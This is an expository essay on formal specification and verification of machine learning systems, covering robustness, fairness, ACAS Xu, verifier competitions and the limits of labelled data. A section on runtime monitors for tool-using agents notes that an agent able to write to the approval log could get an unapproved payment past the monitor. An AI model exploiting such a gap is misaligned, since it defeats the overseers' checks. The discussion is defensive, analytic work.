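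The algebra is complete, but it doesn't determine which ε matters. If the bank worries that applicants misremember their income by a few hundred pounds, an ε of 0.02 is enough, and the property holds by a wide margin. If it worries that they will lose half their income, ε has to be 0.5, and the property fails. The definition also applies the same ε to income and debt, although people may know one much better than the other. Someone familiar with the bank's applicants could choose a sensible ε.

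Global robustness extends the requirement to every input. If it demanded the same label for any two neighbouring inputs, the bank's rule would fail however small ε was, because an applicant just above a score of zero gets a loan and one just below does not. Any rule that lends to some people and refuses others has such a pair somewhere, as long as the inputs vary continuously. One version that Seshia and colleagues give therefore asks only for similar outputs. With a limit γ on the difference between scores, it becomes

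for all x and x′, ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ γ

The bank's function satisfies this with γ = 3ε. Finding a violation requires comparing two runs of the function. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) lists the distinction between hyperproperties and properties of single runs as one of four ways to classify specifications.

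### Monotonicity and fairness

Monotonicity requires that a better input never gets a worse output:

for all x and x′, x ⪯ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The sign ⪯ stands for an order on the inputs, which somebody has to supply. Seshia and colleagues also use loans as their example: if one applicant earns more than another, all else being equal, and the second gets a loan, the first should get one too. The bank's rule satisfies this condition because it multiplies income by +2. In the formal version, "all else being equal" means that the other inputs are equal. A loan officer who uses the phrase may also mean that the applicants' jobs are equally secure, but job security is not among the inputs.

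Fairness as similar treatment has nearly the same formula as global robustness:

for all x and x′, d(x, x′) ≤ β ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ γ

Here, though, d measures how alike two people are in the respects that ought to count. If d leaves out postcodes, the bank must treat two applicants who differ only in postcode the same way. If d includes postcodes, the bank may treat them differently. A verifier works equally well with either definition of d.

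Other definitions compare groups. Demographic parity requires members of groups a and b to have the same chance of a loan:

Pr(f(x) > 0 | group a) = Pr(f(x) > 0 | group b)

If people in group a tend to owe more, the bank's function can satisfy the first definition and fail this one. A third definition compares the actual decision with the one the bank would have made if the applicant's protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. This requires a causal model of what else would have been different in that case. All three definitions are mathematically precise, but people who agree on every theorem about them can still disagree about which one the bank should meet.

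### Properties over time

Many learned systems act repeatedly, and their specifications have to cover sequences. Bollig gives the example of a variable x that may reach a critical threshold γ but must fall below it again "in the near future". In temporal logic this becomes

G [x ≥ γ ⇒ F₍₀,T₎ (x < γ)]

where F with the subscript means "at some point within the next T seconds". The formula needs a number where the English had "near". The number also changes the kind of property. With a deadline, a run fails for good as soon as T seconds pass with x still too high, so this is a safety property in the strict sense. Without a deadline it is not, because x might always come down later.

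Each of these formulas contains a symbol (ε, d, ⪯ or T) that someone has specified from outside the formula. The critique's first premise, that people decide in the situation what counts as meeting a requirement, therefore applies more to these choices than to the logic around them. This does not make the formulas defective. How serious the problem is depends on how easily people can choose well, which varies greatly from case to case.

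### Collision avoidance with 45 networks

One of the best cases for formal specification is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks.

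Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ at which it lies, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height. The network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

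The third of ten properties is, in words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. "Directly ahead" has become "within about three and a half degrees", and at the specified distances and speeds the aircraft would cover the gap between them in less than a second. An intruder 1,900 feet away is outside the precondition. The specification also excludes three of the 45 networks, which serve cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for a minute or more. Presumably "clear of conflict" can then be good advice even with an intruder straight ahead.

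Each network has 300 hidden units, called ReLUs, that compute max(0, z), so each unit either passes its value on or returns zero. If we fix which of the two every unit does, the whole network is a linear function like the bank's, and standard methods can find its lowest value. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours of computing to prove the third property for all 42 networks.

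The other results were mixed. The program proved the first property for 41 networks and timed out on four. It also timed out on the seventh property, which covers a very large region of inputs. It found a counterexample to the eighth, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

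The second property is the most interesting for the critique. It required that when the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice. Of 36 networks, 35 violated it. Experts later judged the violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may go on doing so. In the notation used earlier for Goguen's argument, the formula's verdict F was "violation" and the experts' verdict V was "fine". The experts discovered what they required by looking at what the system did, as the retrospective hypothesis predicts. However, this supports only the modest reading of the hypothesis, because nothing suggests that the experts could not have written a better second property once they understood the bias.

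ACAS Xu suits formal specification because its inputs are physical quantities with units and because, for most purposes, the lookup table defines the right answer independently of the network. Neither reason has much to do with neural networks. The proofs do not show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid collisions, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. They also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs. At one, the advice was stable within a distance of 0.025 but not 0.05, while at another it was stable out to 0.1, the largest distance they tried. They concluded that people would have to set the acceptable threshold for each input individually.

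### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020 the builders of verification programs have compared them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 programs and 30 sets. ACAS Xu is still one of the sets, but the programs now get 116 seconds per problem, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

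α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108 and was created in two months by two researchers at Stony Brook University using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

Most of the leading programs work by calculating bounds. For the bank's function this is what the worked example did by hand, and the result was exact. In a network with several layers, simple bounds become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show why with two inputs between −1 and 1. Let

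y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a program that doesn't track how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs can conclude only that the sum is between −4 and 4. Bounds that are too wide can keep the program from proving a true property, but they never lead to a false proof. Better methods track the dependence on the inputs. When the bounds are still too wide, the program splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each, which is called branch and bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially, since the underlying problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

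The 94 per cent success rate was achieved on problems whose proposers chose networks and time limits with the programs' abilities in mind. The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They have around 70,000 parameters, while language models in everyday use have billions. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about four gigabytes before verification begins. Research on better search strategies still often uses small pictures of digits and objects. *Mining Verdict Boundaries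 for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pictures to test a new way of searching the cases, which cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

Training a network to be robust also lowers its accuracy. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks that its proposer trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For an ε of 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers as both correct and robust for 66.0 per cent. For an ε of 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be certified. An engineer who picks the larger ε as a precaution gets a classifier that is wrong much more often on undisturbed pictures, so choosing ε requires knowing what the pictures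 are for.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 verifiers, including one for the winner. Many verifiers also model networks using exact real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found counterexamples in the rounded version of networks that had been verified as safe. Better engineering can reduce these faults, and they do not support the ethnomethodological argument.

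### Why so much of the work is on local robustness

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, most notably local robustness. They say this is because it is often impractical, if not impossible, to write down what a network should do with inputs such as images or text, whereas local robustness "remains applicable and well-defined".

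The formula avoids the need to define a pedestrian by comparing the network's output at x with its output at x₀. A network can therefore satisfy the formula however many errors it makes. For example, a network that labels every picture a bus is perfectly robust. In practice, researchers start from pictures that people have labelled and check that the network gives the right label at x₀, so they still rely on human judgement for the correct label.

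Choosing ε involves a second judgement, that every picture within ε of x₀ deserves the same label. This is hard to doubt for a change of one brightness step, but it may be false for larger changes, and a network that kept its answer would then be making a mistake. The formula also doesn't cover some changes that people would hardly notice. If the camera shifts slightly to the left, many pixel values change by a lot, although the street is the same. Seshia asks whether an alteration that fools a classifier could occur in practice, what happens when large pixel changes leave the scene equivalent, and how the error affects the system that contains the network. Seshia's examples from a simulated emergency brake include one misclassification that is of no concern and another that is a real hazard, and local robustness does not distinguish between them.

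Local robustness is also limited in which inputs it covers. A specification should cover the inputs the network will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases this set has no precise definition. Specifications usually cover small regions around known examples instead. If a verifier proves robustness around 200 pictures, the proof does not cover a new picture that falls outside those regions.

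Tools have reinforced the habit. The competition's standard specification language, VNN-LIB, was developed around local robustness and could describe only one run of one network. Even a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express relations between several networks, and all the problem sets in that year's main track were available in both the old and new formats. The new version should make similar treatment and monotonicity easier to state, but it will not help anyone define what counts as a pedestrian.

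### From numbers to scenes

A verifier proves a property of a function from numbers to numbers. People want to know something about the things those numbers represent. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two the embedding gap. They write e for the function that turns things in the problem into numbers, f for the network, and u for the function that turns its output back into something meaningful. The surrounding program uses the combination u ∘ f ∘ e. A proof about the program then needs three parts:

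1. The network f has a certain property.
2. Any network with that property makes u ∘ f ∘ e behave correctly.
3. If u ∘ f ∘ e behaves correctly, so does the whole program.

Verifiers deliver the first part, but the second can fail even in trivial cases. Suppose an input can be "no" or "yes", which a programmer encodes as 0 and 1. To keep the search fast, the usual specification lets the input be any number between 0 and 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which matches no answer a person could give.

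In this example a programmer can write e down and repair the specification. The examples of e that Cordeiro and colleagues give, such as resizing an image or rescaling its values, are all of this kind. For a car, however, the step from the street to the pixels also includes the weather, the lens and whatever people happen to be wearing. Seshia and colleagues represent that step by a "renderer" R, which turns a description s of a scene into an image, and define semantic robustness as

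for all s and s′, s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Similar scenes should get similar answers, even when their pixels are very different. This requirement is much closer to what people want. But the formula needs a list of scene features, a measure of similarity between scenes, and a renderer that resembles the world, and the paper leaves all three largely to future work.

Some of the competition's problems are small attempts at such a renderer. In one, a network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance, which is a fact about the scene. The proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, so whether real roads look like those pictures must be checked separately. Another set of problems concerns whether a robot's classification of an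 object in a room stays the same when its camera moves. The movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than the camera would move as the robot drove across the room.

Language has the same gap. The safeNLP problem set includes a classifier for messages in which people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its proposers took such sentences, produced variants meant to preserve the meaning, partly with a language model, and converted them all into points in a 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box around each group of points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box as a question of this kind. How much the proof establishes about sentences depends on whether the variants kept the meaning and whether the next person's wording lands inside a box. "Are you real?" might be such a question,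 or it might be an annoyed customer's reaction to a price. Like Dourish and Button's "hello", it has to be understood from its place in the conversation, but the classifier receives only one sentence at a time.

The critique therefore applies little to the first of Cordeiro's three parts, which is mathematics. It applies to the second wherever e is something people do, such as recognising what a remark means. Most of the critique doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, because instruments measure distance and speed in much the same way whoever is flying.

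### Rules for what agents do

Language models increasingly work as agents, programs that carry out a task by calling tools: they send emails, change files or make payments. Nobody can verify the model itself at this size. Engineers can, however, write formal rules about the sequence of tool calls. A call is already a symbol with exact arguments, so a rule about payments does not need a definition of what a payment looks like. "No payment without a recorded approval" becomes

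for every invoice i and amount a, G [pay(i, a) ⇒ ONCE approve(i, a)]

where ONCE means "at some earlier moment". This is a safety property in the strict sense. It also has a practical advantage over the properties of networks. A monitor can sit between the model and the tools, check each call before it takes effect, and stop the one that would break the rule. The rule then holds whatever the model's weights are, provided that every payment goes through the monitor.

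Several systems from 2026 work in this way. *VIGIL* (2026) introduces a language for rules that apply to the whole run, such as a rule that one call must come before another. The system turns each decision into a single query to a constraint solver, and when a rule is broken, the solver's answer also identifies the offending call. *Soteria* (2026) distinguishes contracts, which constrain one call at a time, from policies over sequences of calls. Its monitor blocks a forbidden call before execution, and a plan that the system has verified beforehand gives the agent another way to continue. A language model writes the first draft of the formal rules from the organisation's written policy, and if it mistranslates the policy, the monitor enforces the mistaken rule.

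*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested such rules offline, with a monitor that examined recorded runs and did not block a live agent. The recordings came from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of security tests for agents. The rules were in a temporal logic that can refer to particular data and to time limits. General-purpose rules raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of the runs in which nothing was wrong, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which cites the study. If a monitor had enforced those rules live, it would have interrupted these harmless runs, and its users would have had some sympathy with the operators in Button's print shop. More specific rules might do much better, so the figure does not show that formal rules for agents must be clumsy.

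The study's main finding was that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the record of the run contains as on what the language can express. Under the payment rule, if a manager approves an invoice by telephone, the record contains no approval and the monitor blocks a legitimate payment. If the agent can write to the approval log itself, the monitor may accept a payment that no manager has seen. The formula is the same in both cases, and the fault is in the link between the symbol "approve" and the act of approving. An organisation can strengthen that link, for instance by accepting approvals only through a form that the agent cannot fill in, but it would then be changing how its managers work to fit the formula.

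Even a well-kept record does not show whether the rules are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of explicit rules for agents' tools, warns that its rules should be read as an executable policy and "not as a proof that the policy is complete". A manager who writes "fine, once the goods have arrived" has approved the payment on a condition. A programmer can add a field for conditions, but the next manager may write "fine, unless Legal objects". The et cetera problem is whether this series ever ends. For payments, an organisation can end it by accepting only yes or no and sending everything else to a person.

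## Words whose meaning comes from labelled examples

A firm can make its managers answer yes or no, but nobody can do the same to a street. Suppose an engineer requires that a car's detector, the network that draws boxes around things in camera images, "shall detect every pedestrian". A first attempt to formalise this might be

for every image x and every person p visible in x,
pedestrian(p) ⇒ some box b in f(x) has IoU(b, box(p)) ≥ 0.5

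IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The formula specifies how closely a box has to fit, but not who counts as a pedestrian. Someone walking along the pavement clearly does, but a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a toddler in a pushchair and a worker standing in a trench are less clear, and the answer may depend on what the label is for. A car must brake for the worker, but a program that predicts who is about to cross the road would do badly if it treated the worker like everyone else on foot. The formula doesn't contain the word's grounding, which is whatever links "pedestrian" to people in the street or to the pixels that show them.

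*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) discusses a similar requirement and lists what an engineer would have to add: which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must still find them, and how many times in a row it can miss them before the car does something unsafe. An engineer can put numbers on distance, cover and misses, but the characteristics that make someone a pedestrian are harder to specify.

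### The dataset as a specification

Seshia and colleagues mostly rely on earlier papers when they judge such tasks "very hard, if not impossible" to specify formally. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives the brief reason that people use machine learning for vision because they cannot state clear requirements for it.

On one reading, "impossible" is too strong. A trained detector is a mathematical function that separates pedestrians from everything else more or less well. If a network did this perfectly, its weights would formally define "pedestrian", although nobody could read the definition. But it would be hard to confirm that the network was perfect, because its output could only be compared with how people label the pictures.

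*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes the difficulty in terms of complexity science, calling a pedestrian an "emergent phenomenon" relative to an image's pixel values. Goguen used "emergent" differently, for events that the members of a group construct together. A pedestrian can be emergent in the paper's sense, since no single pixel contains one, even if everybody agrees about who is a pedestrian. The paper's remark explains why the formula is hard to write, but it doesn't support the ethnomethodological critique.

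In practice, labelled pictures do the work. Burton counts the use of training data "in place of a detailed specification" among the new problems for safety engineers. Read as a specification, a dataset of m pairs is the condition

f(x_i) = y_i for i = 1, …, m

This condition is formal and a program can check it quickly, but it is very weak. A program that stored the m pictures with their labels and answered "no pedestrian" to every other picture would satisfy it. A useful detector does better because the network's design and training procedure favour some of the many functions that fit the labels. The condition does not ensure that the chosen function labels new pictures as the annotators would, so engineers hold back some labelled pictures for testing. Those labels usually come from the same annotators, who followed the same written instructions.

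### Garfinkel's coders

Garfinkel studied people doing this kind of work in the 1960s. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes two graduate students who filled in a coding sheet for each of 1,582 patient folders from a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that researchers could find out how the clinic selected people for treatment. Garfinkel made the routine check of how well the coders agreed, but he also wanted to know how they got from a folder to an entry on the sheet.

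He found that they relied on what he called ad hoc considerations, several of which he named after phrases people might use for them. With "et cetera", a coder treats an instruction as covering a case it does not mention. With "unless", the coder sets an instruction aside because following it would give an obviously silly result. With "let it pass", the coder accepts an entry that doesn't quite fit. For example, a coder may have to mark on the sheet whether the patient or the clinic ended contact when the last note in the folder is "will phone back". A coder who knows how clinics work might tick "patient".

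Even if the instructions had covered unfinished notes, coders would still have needed their knowledge of the clinic to apply them. Garfinkel conceded that one could write strict, mechanical rules for every item on the sheet. But he argued that the coders also had to claim that their entries reported what had really happened at the clinic, and for this they had to read each folder as someone who knew the clinic would. When coders tried to suppress their ad hoc considerations and still find a clear meaning in the instructions, they became bewildered. Garfinkel compared complaints about these considerations to complaining that a building's walls block the view of what holds up the roof. The procedure was also circular, since the coders used their knowledge of how the clinic worked to produce data about how it worked.

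Two coders at one clinic provide little evidence for a claim about all instructions. The distinction between a mechanical rule and an entry that reports a real event is more robust. Applying a rule such as "label every patch of more than 500 orange pixels" takes no judgement, but someone has to judge whether the rule finds construction workers.

### Annotators and their guidelines

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) repeats an earlier argument that much labelling for machine learning is a form of structured content analysis, a social science method in which "coders" sort items into the categories of a written scheme. The comparison with Garfinkel's clinic is therefore quite direct.

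Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions given to annotators who label data for automated driving. Interviewees raised poor coverage of edge cases (rare or ambiguous scenes) in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A quality expert with 18 years' experience said that the more one tries to define edge cases, the more exceptions one finds, which is very close to the et cetera problem.

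A second paper from this interview project, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), describes annotators who had to mark the "relevant" pedestrians. The guidelines did not strictly define the word, and it was unclear whether it covered a pedestrian on a scooter. Another interviewee objected to expecting annotators to read 140 pages of guidelines. A third reported that annotators sometimes did not understand why they were labelling certain things, and often said they could do better if they knew what the data was meant to train. This fits Garfinkel's account, in which coders filled the gaps in their instructions with what they knew about the clinic. Annotators who don't know the purpose of the labels have less knowledge to fill such gaps with.

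Many of the complaints have simpler causes, such as low pay and short deadlines. Under such pressures, manual checks fell from 10 to 5 per cent in one case, and a list of vehicle types from the United States had no trams. More money would help with the checks, and trams are easy to add to the list. Goguen and Linde's warning about asking people to describe their work also applies to the interviews, which record what specialists say about labelling.

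Measurements of agreement are less dependent on what people say about themselves. The usual statistic for two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. If each finds a pedestrian in a tenth of the pictures, chance alone gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent agreement, so an impressive-sounding 94 per cent comes to a kappa of only 0.67.

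Better instructions can improve agreement between annotators. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports on annotators who looked for arguments with an unstated premise. As the researchers refined the guidelines, agreement on a similar scale rose from 0.018, barely better than chance, to 0.454. The largest gain came when they narrowed the kind of content that counted. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a neglected edge case, in 77 per cent of the guidelines they examined for human evaluation in language research.

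But refining the guidelines does not seem to remove all disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find and repair faults in its guidelines, then gave every item to five annotators. All five chose different labels for only about 1 per cent of items, but disagreement persisted in particular borderline cases. In *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers labelled promotional adjectives in biomedical papers and disagreed on 119 of 550 samples. The guidelines were not sufficient for words like "emerging" and "latest". They nearly always required the label "hype" for exaggerated adjectives, yet one annotator looked for cases in which the exaggeration was justified, in effect adding the kind of unstated "unless" that Garfinkel found in the use of rules.

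A newcomer is a good test of written instructions, because if the instructions are sufficient, someone who has nothing else should do as well as everyone else. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a third round of labelling in which a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7 per cent of the items, and the other two in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The experienced annotators had presumably learned something from working together that was not in the instructions, though the newcomer may also simply have been a poor annotator. The team revised the guidelines after several rounds of discussion, so the text may now include some of what the experienced annotators had learned.

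High agreement would not refute Garfinkel either, because he never claimed that coders must disagree. Coders who fill gaps in the same way will agree. Agreement can also come from the labelling tool. *BMD-45* (2026), a set of traffic-camera images from developing cities, reports a kappa of about 0.86 for vehicle types, but its annotators started with boxes already on the screen. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) used a similar procedure for Indian traffic, and volunteers left about 83 per cent of such annotations unchanged. Most of these may well have been correct, but an annotator who trusted the tool too much would also have left them unchanged.

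### What a label keeps and what it loses

Learned systems have one advantage over the systems Goguen criticised, because their builders do not have to get experts to explain what they know. An annotator who cannot say why the shape behind a hedge is a person can still draw a box around it, and a network trained on thousands of such boxes may find similar shapes behind other hedges. The system therefore acquires some tacit competence without anybody putting it into words. However, this is the competence of someone labelling recorded images, which overlaps only partly with a driver's.

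The label does not include the annotator's reasons. Labelling teams also usually reduce several judgements to one. *BMD-45* used a program that averaged the corners of the boxes, chose the most common label, and picked at random when labels tied, which happened in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a close modern counterpart to Garfinkel's study, two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist decided wherever they differed. The haematologist's answer then became the standard for judging an AI system. This team sorted the disagreements into types, for instance by whether they would have changed a clinical decision, but most training procedures do not use such information.

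How a team combines judgements can affect what the network learns. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators would call a person on a scooter a pedestrian. With one annotator per picture, a network trained with the usual loss on many such pictures will settle at a probability of about 0.6. With a majority vote among three independent annotators, the share of pictures labelled "pedestrian" is

0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648

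and with five it is about 0.68. The number of annotators, which is largely a matter of budget, has changed how confidently the network calls scooter riders pedestrians. Some researchers avoid this by training on the whole distribution of labels, one of several approaches that *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) lists. The network then receives the fact that people disagreed, but still not what they disagreed about.

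Experts can agree that a thing is present but disagree about where it ends. *RipBench* (2026) is a collection of images of rip currents, which are narrow flows of water away from a beach. Two experts each redrew boxes on 200 frames that the other had labelled, having already agreed that a current was present. The median IoU between their boxes was 0.805, about what one gets by shifting a box sideways by a ninth of its width. At least half of the pairs would have failed a specification that required an IoU of 0.9. The median ought to be higher for pedestrians, whose edges are sharper than water's, but the 0.5 in the formula at the start of this section also needs to be justified by this kind of measurement.

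The missing reasons matter most when a new kind of case comes up. If an annotator labels the worker in the trench a pedestrian "because the car could hit them", a colleague can apply the same reason to someone lying in the road, or dispute it. A network's score of 0.3 for the person in the road comes with no reason to apply or dispute. Engineers can collect pictures of people lying in roads, have them labelled and retrain the network, but this is slow and expensive. Recording the reasons separately would help, much as Goguen and Luqi recommended for requirements. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees wanted a record of which version of the rules each batch of labels followed.

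### Specifying part of the task

Engineers who cannot define "pedestrian" can often write down something that is true of pedestrians, which gives them a partial specification. People are rarely more than 2.5 metres tall, for example. For an upright person facing a simple camera, the height in metres is roughly

H = h · d / F

where h is the height of the box in pixels, d the distance in metres and F the focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000 and d = 20, a box 90 pixels high corresponds to a height of 1.8 metres, and one 400 pixels high to 8 metres. The second is almost certainly a mistake. Engineers can use such a condition to find bad labels, to penalise the network during training, or to raise an alarm while the car is driving.

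Other partial specifications relate one picture to another. Seshia and colleagues describe semantic invariance, which divides the possible inputs into classes X₁, X₂, … and requires

f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ belong to the same class

If a class contains all versions of a picture with a car at different places or sizes, the network must produce the same output for all of them when classifying whether a car is present. This requirement covers many changes that the robustness formulas leave out, such as a slight camera movement.

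The arithmetic and the equations are formal, but the 2.5-metre limit and the classes come from people who know what pedestrians and cars are like, and unusual cases still produce exceptions. Someone on stilts is too tall. A car that shrinks to three pixels is no longer recognisable as a car, so somebody has to decide how small it can get before the class no longer applies. Such a condition can also do harm if the system deletes every detection that violates it, because the car would then fail to register the person on stilts. A wrongly handled exception does much less harm if the system only raises an alarm.

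### Measuring what people can see

Local robustness leaves the engineer to decide how much change to an image a network should tolerate. Hu and colleagues require that changes which do not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either, and they find the limit by experiment.

They start with a task, deciding whether a picture contains a car, and a list of things that can go wrong with a picture. A checklist of hazards for computer vision helped them reduce 50 transformations to eight, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. They measure the size of a change with an existing score for image quality, VIF, which is 1 when the changed image x′ is as good as the original x:

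Δ_v(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

Δ_v is zero if people could not see the change or if it improved the picture. About 2,000 people recruited online saw original and changed pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the researchers sorted the pictures by Δ_v and used a statistical test to find the threshold t at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, t was 0.84.

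The resulting requirement is

accuracy of f on images with Δ_v ≤ t ≥ accuracy of f on the originals

A second version, with its own threshold, compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels for the test images. The researchers checked 13 networks by sampling, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close. With random noise, the accuracy of one widely used network, ResNet50, fell by an average of 0.0045. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the drop could have been as large as

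0.0045 + 1.645 · 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

and the requirement allows no drop at all. This is a statistical test and not a proof.

This improves on picking ε by intuition, because anyone who doubts the 0.84 can repeat the experiment. The inequality and the test are formal, but the threshold records what a particular group of people could see in particular pictures. For frost, it was 0.61 in a second collection with much lower resolution. The experiment also measures how well people recognize things under bad conditions, not how they decide what counts as a pedestrian. Frost on the lens makes a construction worker harder to see but doesn't affect whether the worker is a pedestrian, and the version of the requirement that uses accuracy still needs labels to settle that.

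### Allowing a bounded number of errors

Burton's approach gives up the demand that the network be right every time. The starting point is a contract

for all inputs i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A states assumptions about the surroundings, M is the learned system, including any checks on its output, and G is a guarantee such as "the system reports every pedestrian within 50 metres". Since nobody can prove this for all inputs on a real road, Burton replaces it with

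Pr(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is an acceptance criterion, for example 99.5 per cent. Further conditions can limit the number of errors in a row, which matters because a car can often recover from one missed frame but not from fifty.

Goguen argued only against complete formalisation, so limiting how often the system may be wrong is a sensible response to his argument. The idea came from safety engineering, though, and not from sociology.

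The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and Burton points out that nobody can fully describe this for something as complex as driving. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1 per cent of daytime pictures and 5 per cent of night-time ones. If 2 per cent of the test pictures show night, the failure rate is about 0.2 per cent and the detector passes. If customers do a fifth of their driving at night, the rate is about 1.1 per cent and the detector fails. The inequality is the same in both cases, but to apply it an engineer has to know how much the car's buyers will drive at night.

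Labels set another limit, because somebody has to decide whether each picture shows a pedestrian before anyone can count failures of G. If annotators disagree about one picture in a hundred, a measured failure rate of one in ten thousand depends mostly on whose labels the engineer used. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a more general regress, in which every probability rests on knowledge that can itself be questioned. It concludes that a good safety argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as numbers, and that engineers should keep revising the argument after the system goes into use.

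### Using a network as a predicate

Another option is to let a network supply the meaning of the word inside the formula. Let g be a network trained to recognise pedestrians in the car's path, and f the network that controls the brakes. One can then write

for every image x, g(x) > 0.5 ⇒ f(x) = brake

Here "g(x) > 0.5" is a neural predicate that stands in for "there is a pedestrian in the path". Because g is a function with fixed weights, the whole formula has an exact mathematical meaning. If f and g are both small enough, a verifier can treat them as one larger network and search for an image on which g detects a pedestrian and f does not brake.

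A proof would establish that the two networks agree in this respect. If g misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the formula allows f to drive on in exactly those cases. Training g separately helps, but if both networks learned from labels that left out people on scooters, both may miss the same scooter and the proof will still succeed. "Every image" also includes every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and g may well find pedestrians in some of them. The verifier will then report counterexamples that no camera would record, unless somebody adds a condition that picks out realistic images. That condition is as hard to write as the definition of a pedestrian, and engineers may be tempted to train a third network for it.

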